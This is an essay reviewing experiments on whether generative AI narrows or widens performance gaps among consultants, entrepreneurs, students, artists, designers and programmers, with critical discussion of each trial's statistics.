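The researchers designed one set of tasks for each side of the frontier. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple instructions. The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. When GPT-4 received all this material and the instructions, it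 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: SD of quality between consultants | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: share who chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: how coherent the advice seemed (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

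On the brand case, AI made consultants faster but on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right, although they were free to ignore it. Graders who had not been told the answer found the AI users' advice more coherent and persuasive, even when it was wrong. The training improved work on the shoe project slightly, but consultants who received it did worst on the brand case. The gap between them and the untrained AI users on that case could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If it is real, the training made people more fluent with GPT-4 without teaching them what Cowen called "knowing when to defer".

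The researchers designed this single case so that a 2023 model would get it wrong. It cannot show how often such mistakes happen at work, and newer models might solve it. The main published results also do not show whether the strongest consultants were better at rejecting the model's wrong answer, which would have been the most direct test of judgement in any of these trials.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that the weaker half of the consultants gained more on the shoe project. In the 2023 draft, quality rose by 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half, and by more than 40% overall. These figures are often quoted, and Cruces and colleagues still repeat them. The version published in *Organization Science* in 2026 gives an average improvement of 32% (29.9% with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% with the training added) and shows the two halves only in a graph. Both versions report that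 consultants with AI worked 25.1% faster and completed 12.2% more tasks.

The graph compares consultants' scores on the first task with their scores once they had AI, so levelling and regression to the mean would look the same on it. Regression to the mean could be large here because scores on the first task predicted scores on the next one poorly. Across all three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe project, on average. AI may have weakened the link, since two thirds of the consultants had it, but a noisy first test would also weaken it.

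Scores also varied more among consultants with AI than among those without it, which casts doubt on simple levelling. If everyone had handed in much the same GPT-4 answer, scores would have bunched together. But relative to the average score, the spread hardly changed with GPT-4 alone and fell somewhat with the training. Some consultants evidently got better results from GPT-4 than others did, but one session is not enough to tell whether they would do so again.

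### Trials that found amplification

Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and tracked their revenues and profits over several months. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, the adviser had no significant effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well seem to have gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly seem to have lost. The two groups asked similar questions, so the more successful owners were probably better at choosing which advice to follow or at carrying it out.

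This is a more realistic test than a half-hour assignment because the results affected the owners' own businesses. It is also harder to interpret. Each of the two effects was estimated from only part of the sample, so both are less certain than the average effect, which was itself indistinguishable from zero. Small firms' profits also vary for many reasons unrelated to advice.

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, ran a competition in Spain in March and April 2023 in which 142 undergraduates debated economic questions such as rent control. Nobody could use AI in the first round, which measured their initial skill. Roldán-Monés then randomly gave half of them 20 minutes of training and access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to prepare for the later rounds. The rest could use only ordinary internet sources. Each student spoke for five minutes per debate, and three experienced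 judges, unaware of the experiment, scored the recordings.

ChatGPT raised scores by 0.15 SD on average, which could easily be chance. Among students in the top half of the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 0.47 SD higher than those without it. In the bottom half it made no difference. Roldán-Monés also found that scores rose by 12% among students on merit scholarships, but by an insignificant 1.7% among the others. The stronger students improved in four of the five categories that the judges marked, including rebuttal and the credibility of their evidence. The weaker students did not make a better case with ChatGPT, though they presented it more clearly.

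Unlike the graph of consultants' scores, this comparison has a control group at each skill level. But splitting 142 students by skill and by access to ChatGPT leaves only about 35 in each group. With one score per student, the standard error would be about 0.24 SD for each half's gain and about 0.34 SD for the difference between the two gains. Using several debates per student reduces these errors, but probably not enough to establish a difference of 0.47 SD. The experiment is a reason to doubt that AI always levels performance, but it gives only a rough idea of how much AI might amplify differences.

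### Why the results differ

The trials differ in many ways at once. The table leaves out the brand case, for which there is no comparison by skill.

| Trial | What people had to produce | Time per piece of work | Weaker performers | Stronger performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | A short document | About 30 minutes | Gained more | Gained less |
| Cruces and colleagues | An email | About 10 minutes | +1.24 SD | +0.83 SD |
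| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Typed replies | About 40 minutes | +36% | No clear change |
| Ni and colleagues | Typed replies | About 8 minutes | +0.81 points, probably too high | −0.28 points, doubtful |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe project | 18 written answers | More than an hour in all | Gained more, but not compared with a control group | Gained less |
| Otis and colleagues | Business decisions | Several months | Lost | Gained |
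| Roldán-Monés | A speech and a rebuttal | 15 minutes to prepare, 5 to speak | No gain | +0.47 SD |

Roldán-Monés suggests that weaker people gain more when they can copy the AI's answer, and stronger people gain more when they can't. In the Argentine experiment, 64% of those who used the assistant copied its text in full into their reply, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. This is close to the simplest formula in the previous section, in which people hand in either their own work or the AI's. Debaters and shopkeepers can't just copy the answer, because a debater has to explain an argument aloud and defend it against an opponent, and a shopkeeper has to act on the advice.

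But copying isn't essential to levelling. Roldán-Monés wrote that the agents in the American study had copied the assistant's answers more than 80% of the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the weaker agents still gained far more than the stronger ones. The brand case also shows that a wrong answer helps nobody, even if it is easy to copy. A better explanation is based on which part of the work the AI takes over, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The support assistant supplied the know-how that distinguished good agents from poor ones. ChatGPT gave the debaters material, but they still had to select it, deliver it and answer objections, and stronger students were presumably better at all three.

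Having to choose among suggestions could favour stronger people, as in the draft-choosing example. The Kenyan trial fits this best, since both groups asked similar questions and only one seems to have benefited from the answers. Alibaba's records allow a more direct check, because the AI's diagnosis can be compared with the category the agent finally recorded. Agents in the top fifth used 19.7% of suggestions when the two matched and 15.5% when they did not, while the lowest fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%. Ni and colleagues conclude that the two groups were about equally selective, since the differences are 4.2 and 3.4 points. In proportion, though, top agents were 27% more likely to use a suggestion when it matched, and the weakest agents only 9%. Neither group was very selective. A poor suggestion in a support chat is usually easy to correct in the next message, whereas a business owner who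 acts on bad advice may not find out for weeks.

Task length explains little by itself. The gap widened in the debates, which were among the shortest tasks, but narrowed among the support agents at the American company, who used their assistant for months. A long task may favour experts when it contains more decisions that AI can't make for them, but none of these researchers varied only the length of a task.

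Ceiling effects explain at most some of the levelling. In Argentina, 21% of the more educated people with AI scored 9.75 or higher out of 10, compared with 13% of the less educated, so the test probably understated the more educated group's gain a little. The consultants' average on the shoe project was below 6 out of 10, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the number of chats an agent can resolve in an hour has no fixed maximum. A ceiling also cannot turn a gain into a loss, yet in a law-exam experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, AI helped the weakest students enormously while the best students' marks fell. Over-reliance on AI could explain that fall, as could regression to the mean if the researchers did not allow for it.

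Differences in how much people used AI do not explain the pattern either. In Argentina, both education groups sent the assistant about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. The more educated group gave somewhat more detailed instructions, which may be why a small gap remained. In the American support centre, strong and weak agents followed the suggestions at similar rates. At Alibaba, top agents used the assistant less, but if each use had been equally helpful, the top fifth would still have gained almost half as much as the lowest fifth. Top agents may even have been right to use it less, if it could do little to help them.

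The choice of participants limits all of these comparisons. Alibaba's "top performers" were the best of its recent recruits, and most of the consultants were early in their careers. Trials that do include senior people usually give them the same task as their juniors. Lichtinger objects in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that juniors and seniors do different work in real offices. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. AI is generally better at the junior's work, so a trial in which both write a memo can show that the junior gains more from AI, but not whether the firm will still need her to write it.

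## Trials with artists and writers

Most of the office trials tested people early in their careers or people with no shared profession. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 50 professional artists, who had worked in the visual arts for 22 years on average. It compared them with 49 laypeople matched on education and on whether English was their first language. Both groups used the same image generator.

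### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

Participants worked online for about 18 minutes with Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image generator. In the copying task, they looked at an original picture and wrote a prompt (an instruction to the generator) of up to 30 words to reproduce it as closely as possible. In the creative task, they tried to get a picture as different as possible from the original in both content and style. This was harder because the first words of the prompt were fixed. For example, if the original showed a classic grey Mini Cooper, the prompt already began by asking for a photo of one. Each task had four originals, and participants had two minutes for each prompt. The generator made four pictures from each prompt, and the participant picked one.

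Eisenmann and colleagues scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content or style get similar lists. The score, called cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists match exactly. A higher score is better in the copying task but worse in the creative task.

| | Copying task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|
| Artists compared with laypeople | 0.03 better | 0.02 better |
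| GPT-4o compared with artists | No clear difference | 0.05 better |
| GPT-4o compared with laypeople | 0.04 better | 0.07 better |

Most participants' scores were close together, so the artists' small leads amount to roughly 0.7 standard deviations between participants in copying and 0.4 in the creative task. A randomly chosen artist would therefore outscore a randomly chosen layperson about 70% of the time in copying and a little over 60% in the creative task.

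In the creative task, artists' scores varied more than laypeople's (an SD of 0.054, against 0.034), so the artists' lead was larger among the best performers. If both groups' scores followed bell curves, about one artist in five would beat a score that only one layperson in forty would beat. CLIP measured how different a picture was, but didn't measure its quality.

Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that expertise transfers to AI, meaning that skills artists had developed by making pictures, such as analysing an image and knowing the words for its style, helped them write prompts. The artists' greater experience with AI did not explain their lead, because experience had no reliable link with scores once the researchers controlled for who was an artist. Effort may explain part of it. The artists came from a co-author's professional network, and 22% of them waived the €3.75 fee, whereas the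 laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The artists also wrote longer prompts, which tended to score better. Eisenmann and colleagues reply that such motivation is part of what makes someone an artist.

The experiment cannot show whether AI widened or narrowed the gap, because nobody did the tasks without it. AI may have narrowed it considerably, since the artists would presumably have won by far more than 0.7 SD if everyone had copied the pictures by hand. The experiment also cannot show whether the artists had any separate skill with AI. *Artly* (2026), a paper about AI feedback for digital artists, notes that novices gained more from AI in several studies, though experts often still produced better work with it.

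Eisenmann and colleagues also had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o write ten prompts for each original, under the same word limit as the human participants. It matched the artists at copying, and its lead over them in the creative task was more than twice their lead over the laypeople. On average, a layperson could have closed the gap with the artists by letting GPT-4o write the prompt. People produced the best single result in each task, but they had nearly 400 attempts per task, compared with GPT-4o's 40.

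The artists were no better than the laypeople at picking the best of the four versions. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because the four versions were usually almost the same.

### Stories and advertisements

Two earlier experiments did include people working without AI. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the first, in which 293 people in Britain wrote eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. They were randomly assigned to three groups: one worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. They could not paste the ideas into their stories. Six hundred ordinary readers then rated the stories on scales from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 0.31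 points and for "usefulness", meaning suitability for the audience and for publication, by 0.45 points.

Before writing, each participant listed ten words as different from one another as possible, a quick test of creative thinking. Writers with low scores gained most from AI, while those with high scores gained almost nothing. When given five AI ideas, the two groups wrote about equally good stories. This is better evidence of levelling than some of the office trials provide. The test was separate from the stories and there was a control group, so regression to the mean cannot explain the result. But a ten-word test is a poor measure of writing skill, and Doshi and Hauser did not study professional writers.

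In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertising copy and measured its quality by clicks on social media. Some participants used AI as a "ghostwriter" to write most of the text, while others used it as a "sounding board" to comment on their own writing. Using AI as a sounding board improved non-experts' advertisements and narrowed the gap between them and the experts. Using it as a ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because people stayed too close to the AI's draft.

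This result does not fit Roldán-Monés's suggestion that weaker people gain most when they can copy the AI's answer. Non-experts could copy the ghostwriter's text, but the comments helped them instead. The text may not have been good enough to be worth copying, and a newer model might do better.

### Illustrators and designers

Newer trials have given artists and designers more time and more realistic assignments, though mostly with image tools from 2024. Comparable trials with professional musicians or novelists are hard to find.

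*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from August and September 2024 in which 219 illustrators in China drew scenes from well-known novels. Their average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design, so many were closer to students than to established professionals. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator called Tiamat, while a randomly chosen control group of 51 again worked without AI. They had up to 150 minutes for each picture and could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges who did not know who had used AI marked the finished pictures and snapshots of the work in progress taken every 15 minutes.

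AI mainly helped the illustrators in this trial make a decent picture faster. With AI, they reached an average mark of 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, compared with an hour without it. Progress then slowed, and among those who worked for the full 150 minutes, quality did not clearly differ with and without AI. Access to AI led people to stop 24 minutes earlier on average. It also raised the quality of finished pictures by 0.15 standard deviations, though this difference could be due to chance.

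Chen and colleagues stress that 36% of illustrators produced a worse picture with AI than without it, although AI raised quality at any point in the work. This is weak evidence of harm, because if AI made no difference and people didn't improve with practice, about half would do worse on their second picture by chance.

The weakest quarter of illustrators gained most from AI, though the differences between quarters could be chance. In the control group, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43), but this tendency was much weaker among those who used AI (0.13). Chen and colleagues think AI took over much of the drawing technique that had separated strong illustrators from weak ones. But the difference between the two correlations is only borderline statistically significant (p is about 0.05), and some people who were offered AI chose not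 to use it.

Some illustrators still made much better pictures with AI than others, so the low correlation does not mean that everyone became equally good. Those who did best with AI were often not the people who had drawn best unaided. They may have been more skilled with AI or just lucky, since each illustrator made only one picture with it.

In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues asked which part of a designer's job AI helps with. They had 120 working designers create an advertisement for a farm product from a poor rural area. The designers were randomly assigned to be allowed to use the image generator Midjourney V6.1 while looking for an idea, while carrying it out, in both stages or in neither. Three design professionals who did not know the purpose of the study rated the work after each stage on a scale from 1 to 7.

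Using AI in the first stage raised the novelty of ideas by about 2.7 points but took about 12 minutes longer. Some of the gain in novelty was probably due to generated images looking more finished than rough sketches. The lead shrank to about 1.6 points in the second stage, when designers without AI developed their sketches.

Designers who used AI only in the second stage took nearly 15 minutes longer than those without it and made about 16 revisions instead of 13. The novelty of their work improved by 0.6 points more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Hou and colleagues conclude that AI disrupts experts' established routines for finishing a design. They contrast this with their earlier experiment with 192 students, in which those not studying design did benefit from AI in the second stage.

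That contrast is less clear than it seems. Students made a statistically significant gain of 0.62 points in novelty, while professionals gained 0.60 with a larger margin of error. The two experiments used different image generators, so this comparison is rough. Within the student experiment, design students' gains differed significantly from other students' on only one of the three qualities rated, the complexity of the design. The evidence that AI slows experts down is stronger. Design students who used AI only in the second stage took 57% longer over that stage than design students without it.

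### Who judges the work

Unlike many office tasks, a story has no right answer, so researchers have to decide whose opinion counts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) show in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* how much the results depend on that choice. They had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models from 2024 imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

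*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that trained writers preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked only from instructions and examples. General readers with a college education tended to judge the AI's writing to be better, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, general readers scored 0.08 for writing quality and trained writers scored 0.41. A trial that uses ordinary readers, as Doshi and Hauser's did, could therefore find an improvement where professionals would see a decline.

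Experts also sometimes prefer AI work to human work. After the researchers fine-tuned an AI model on each author's complete works, the trained writers chose its passages in 62% of comparisons. In interviews afterwards, they said this had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

Raters' beliefs about whether AI was used can also change the result. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found identical text less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped write it. Raters who don't know whether AI was used are better judges of the work, but in a market where artists must disclose their use of AI, these lower ratings could affect who succeeds.

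Creators' opinions of their own work are not a good substitute for a panel's ratings. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their stories no higher when they had AI ideas, although readers did. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial of tools that turn prompts into designs, measured the time saved but left independent expert ratings of quality to later research. Clicks, sales and favourites on art platforms don't require a panel, but they measure popularity. A single mark for creativity can also hide a trade-off between its parts. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that usefulness and novelty diverged when novice designers used AI.

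### The loss of variety

Doshi and Hauser's readers preferred the stories written with AI ideas, but those stories were more alike. They scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of similarity to the average story, a difference of about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Other researchers have found the same pattern in other tasks. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays written by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

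One cause may be that language models tend to produce predictable wording. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared AI continuations of professional short stories with the originals and found the originals consistently harder to predict. The gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use. Less predictable writing also tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point.

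The loss of variety also depends on how people use AI. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who asked for an idea about a sea adventure sent GPT-4 the same fixed one-sentence request. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), an AI given ten different personas produced a varied set of plots. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from a network of people and AI started out less varied than those from AI alone but ended up the most varied of all. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested only a few fixed arrangements. Those studies show that variety can fall when people use AI, but they don't show that it must.

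Skilled users may preserve more variety. In Eisenmann and colleagues' creative task, the artists' pictures differed more from one another than the laypeople's did, and GPT-4o's were the most alike. Chen and colleagues also report that AI did not reduce variety among their illustrators' pictures, but their test would miss most differences in style. They had a computer describe each picture in one sentence and then compared the sentences.

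The best work can get worse even when average quality rises. Suppose a thousand writers produce stories with an average mark of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The best story should score about 99. If AI raises the average to 55 but cuts the standard deviation to 10, the best should score only about 87. These numbers are invented, and the trials do not show that AI has this effect on quality. Stories can become more alike in content while their marks stay just as spread out, and the marks of the consultants in the previous section varied more with AI.

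Similar content can still hurt the best writers' work in a way that ratings don't capture, because originality depends on what everyone else is writing. Each of Doshi and Hauser's readers saw only six stories, two on each topic, so they had little chance to notice repeated plots. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions would notice, and might pay more for a writer whose ideas were unlike the AI's.

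## Trials with programmers

Programmers' work is easier to score than artists' work because researchers can run a program to see whether it works, and companies log every change a developer makes. Programmers also adopted generative AI early, so the trials cover several generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that do a whole task.

### Code completion

GitHub Copilot began as autocomplete that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time than those without it. Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a plausible range of 21% to 89% for this reduction and notes that less experienced programmers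 benefited more. The participants estimated their gain at only about 35%.

The task suited AI unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task was unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The programmers also did not have to fit the new program into a large body of existing code, work that takes up much of a professional's time.

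In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed records of the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot first to randomly chosen developers, while the manufacturer gave it to some teams up to six weeks before others. Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, the gain was 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior staff and 8% to 13% for senior developers.

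Uneven take-up complicates the comparison between juniors and seniors. The companies chose which developers to offer Copilot, but didn't require them to use it. Only about 60% had adopted it after a year, and juniors were more likely to than seniors. Suppose Copilot raises the output of anyone who uses it by 30%, and 80% of juniors but only 40% of seniors use it. Average output would rise by 24% among juniors and 12% among seniors. A researcher comparing the two groups would report levelling, even though the tool was equally useful to users in both.

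Researchers can correct for this by dividing the gain from being offered the tool by the share of people who took it up because of the offer. Cui and colleagues estimated their 26% gain this way, for developers who used Copilot. That helps to explain why Lobentanzer reports smaller gains for developers assigned to Copilot, whether or not they used it, of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

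Take-up probably doesn't explain the whole difference between juniors and seniors. Juniors gained about three times as much, so even if the estimates weren't corrected for take-up, the juniors' rate would have had to be about three times as high, say 90% against 30%. But correcting for take-up can't show how much the seniors who ignored Copilot would have gained from it. They may have seen that it had little to offer them, or they may have preferred their old habits.

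Cui and colleagues also had no access to the code, so they could not judge its quality. They counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. A developer who splits the same work into smaller pull requests will seem more productive.

### Experts in code they knew well

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, designed its 2025 trial to avoid that problem. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

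Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. They could therefore compare the same people's work with and without AI, and nobody could change the size of a job after learning whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

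Developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had known when it would help and used it only then, having access to it should barely have slowed them down. Yet these highly skilled programmers misjudged, on average, when to rely on the tool, and their impression of it was still wrong after they finished the work. This is some of the best evidence that skill at working alone does not automatically bring what Cowen called "knowing when to defer".

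The developers' inexperience with the tool may partly explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although METR gave them basic training. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the rest. They stress that much of what slowed people down was specific to this setting. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer, and relies on the developers' own records of their time.

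METR's trial and Peng and colleagues' experiment used different tools and very different tasks, and METR's included no novices, so together they don't show that AI helps novices and hinders experts. An expert working on an unfamiliar project might have gained a great deal from AI.

### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable.

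| | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results clearly differs from zero. The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

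Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes but makes no difference to the others. Overall, AI would save her 37.5% of her time. But if she keeps those five jobs out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the researchers will find no saving.

METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. Other problems make the direction of the error less certain. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some people off. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the finished jobs were not always comparable. METR believes AI was speeding up developers more in early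 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The trial probably lost the programmers who matter most to the claim about the best practitioners. Someone who has reorganised all her work around agents is unlikely to accept $50 an hour to let chance decide whether she can use them, so this kind of experiment will tend to miss exceptional skill with AI if it exists.

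The remaining data contain a faint sign that some people or jobs gained more than others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on jobs for which developers had predicted a large benefit, so developers could tell to some extent where AI would help. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, but this is weak evidence that some people are better at using AI, because chance would have put somebody well ahead even if AI had helped everyone equally.

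### Apprentices beyond their training

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, published by Brosch, Langer and colleagues in October 2026, reports a field experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. The researchers gave ChatGPT Pro accounts to a randomly chosen group. All the apprentices first did a baseline task without AI. They then did one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two deliberately beyond it, of the kind a junior software or network engineer would do.

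Access to ChatGPT raised scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31% of the available marks. The gain was even larger on the task from the curriculum. Scores roughly doubled, partly because more apprentices attempted an answer. Apprentices with access also did no worse on comprehension questions they answered without AI immediately afterwards.

These gains are very large, but they overstate ChatGPT's advantage because apprentices in the control group had no internet access, as in their official examinations. At work they could have looked up documentation and searched for similar problems. The result does show that AI let people do work they had not trained for, but doubling a score of about 30% still leaves it far from full marks, so it isn't evidence that they could replace the engineers who normally do that work.

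Brosch and colleagues found that apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more from ChatGPT. The difference came mainly from their answers to questions about using AI effectively, rather than about understanding the technology. Their level of education before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference, so AI literacy was not just a proxy for schooling.

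This would fit the idea that skill with AI is separate from solo skill, but other explanations are possible. The apprentices rated their own AI literacy, which was not randomly assigned. Those who had experimented most with ChatGPT may also have been the keenest programmers. A stronger test would compare apprentices who had done equally well on the baseline task.

### A coding agent in a robotics company

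Fares and Herbold (2026) reached a similar conclusion about experience with AI, on much thinner evidence. Their German case study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, followed four engineers who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies. The engineers used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that the company could run on its own server to keep customers' data private. On two days eight weeks apart, they did half of their tasks with the agent and half without it. One engineer missed the second day.

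The programmers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their team leader also gave work done with the agent lower marks on average, though he knew which work that was. The agent did well only on a highly repetitive job, writing the movements between every pair of positions in a list.

Some of the failures came from how the engineers worked. They asked the agent to make every change, even adding a comma, and it often rewrote long stretches of code. Its first answers were often good, but its later answers departed from them as the conversations grew longer. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for success with the agent.

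| Years with the robot software | Previous use of AI | Tasks finished with the agent | Tasks finished without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Weekly | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 10 | Rarely or never | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 7.5 | Almost daily | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 7 | A few times a month | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The engineer who used AI almost daily finished the most tasks with the agent, but only by one, and also finished the most without it. Years in the job were a poor measure of solo skill in this group. The table is therefore about as consistent with the view that the strongest programmer gets the most from AI as it is with Fares and Herbold's conclusion.

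The average result can't be extended to other programmers either, because the agent did not run on a leading model, had to write in a specialised language, and could not see the simulation in which the engineers watch the robot move. Fares and Herbold also cite work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that successive generations of coding tools brought larger gains on individual tasks, but the gains diminished for more complex work.

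### Disagreement about juniors and seniors

A wider review of the literature does not settle who gains most. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) covers 45 studies of AI coding assistants, 27 of which explicitly measured productivity. Only six of those 27 discussed how the results depended on developers' experience, and the review cites five of the six as signs that juniors benefit more.

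The findings on senior developers conflict. Two studies found that they gained less than juniors, one found no significant effect, one found that only experienced developers benefited, and one, based on GitHub records, found that their productivity fell. The agreement about juniors is also weaker than it appears, because one of the five studies, METR's 2025 trial, included only experienced developers, and another, Peng and colleagues' experiment, tested only a single small program.

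Wittig and colleagues could not combine the studies into one estimate because they measured productivity too differently. The 27 studies drew on surveys, experiments and activity logs, and used 91 separate measures. This may explain some of the disagreement about senior developers. A senior developer who spends more time reviewing juniors' AI-written code will look less productive when researchers count only her own contributions, even if the team produces more.

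Whether AI seemed to help also depended on how researchers measured productivity. When developers reported their own impressions, 71% of the results were positive, compared with 55% when researchers used objective measures. The developers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them, though the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated their gain. Programmers' own accounts of how much AI helps them are therefore poor evidence of which of them use it best.

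Experience with AI tools had neutral or, more often, positive effects in the four studies that discussed it. As with the German apprentices, this could reflect skill or selection.

### How far the tools have moved

Most of these trials tested tools that are now far out of date. METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, shortly before most of the work in METR's first trial, and it has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

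The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the 27-hour figure could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

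Performance on everyday work seems to lag well behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI to compare the length of task that models completed 80% of the time with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Even so, AI has greatly changed programming at the leading companies. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

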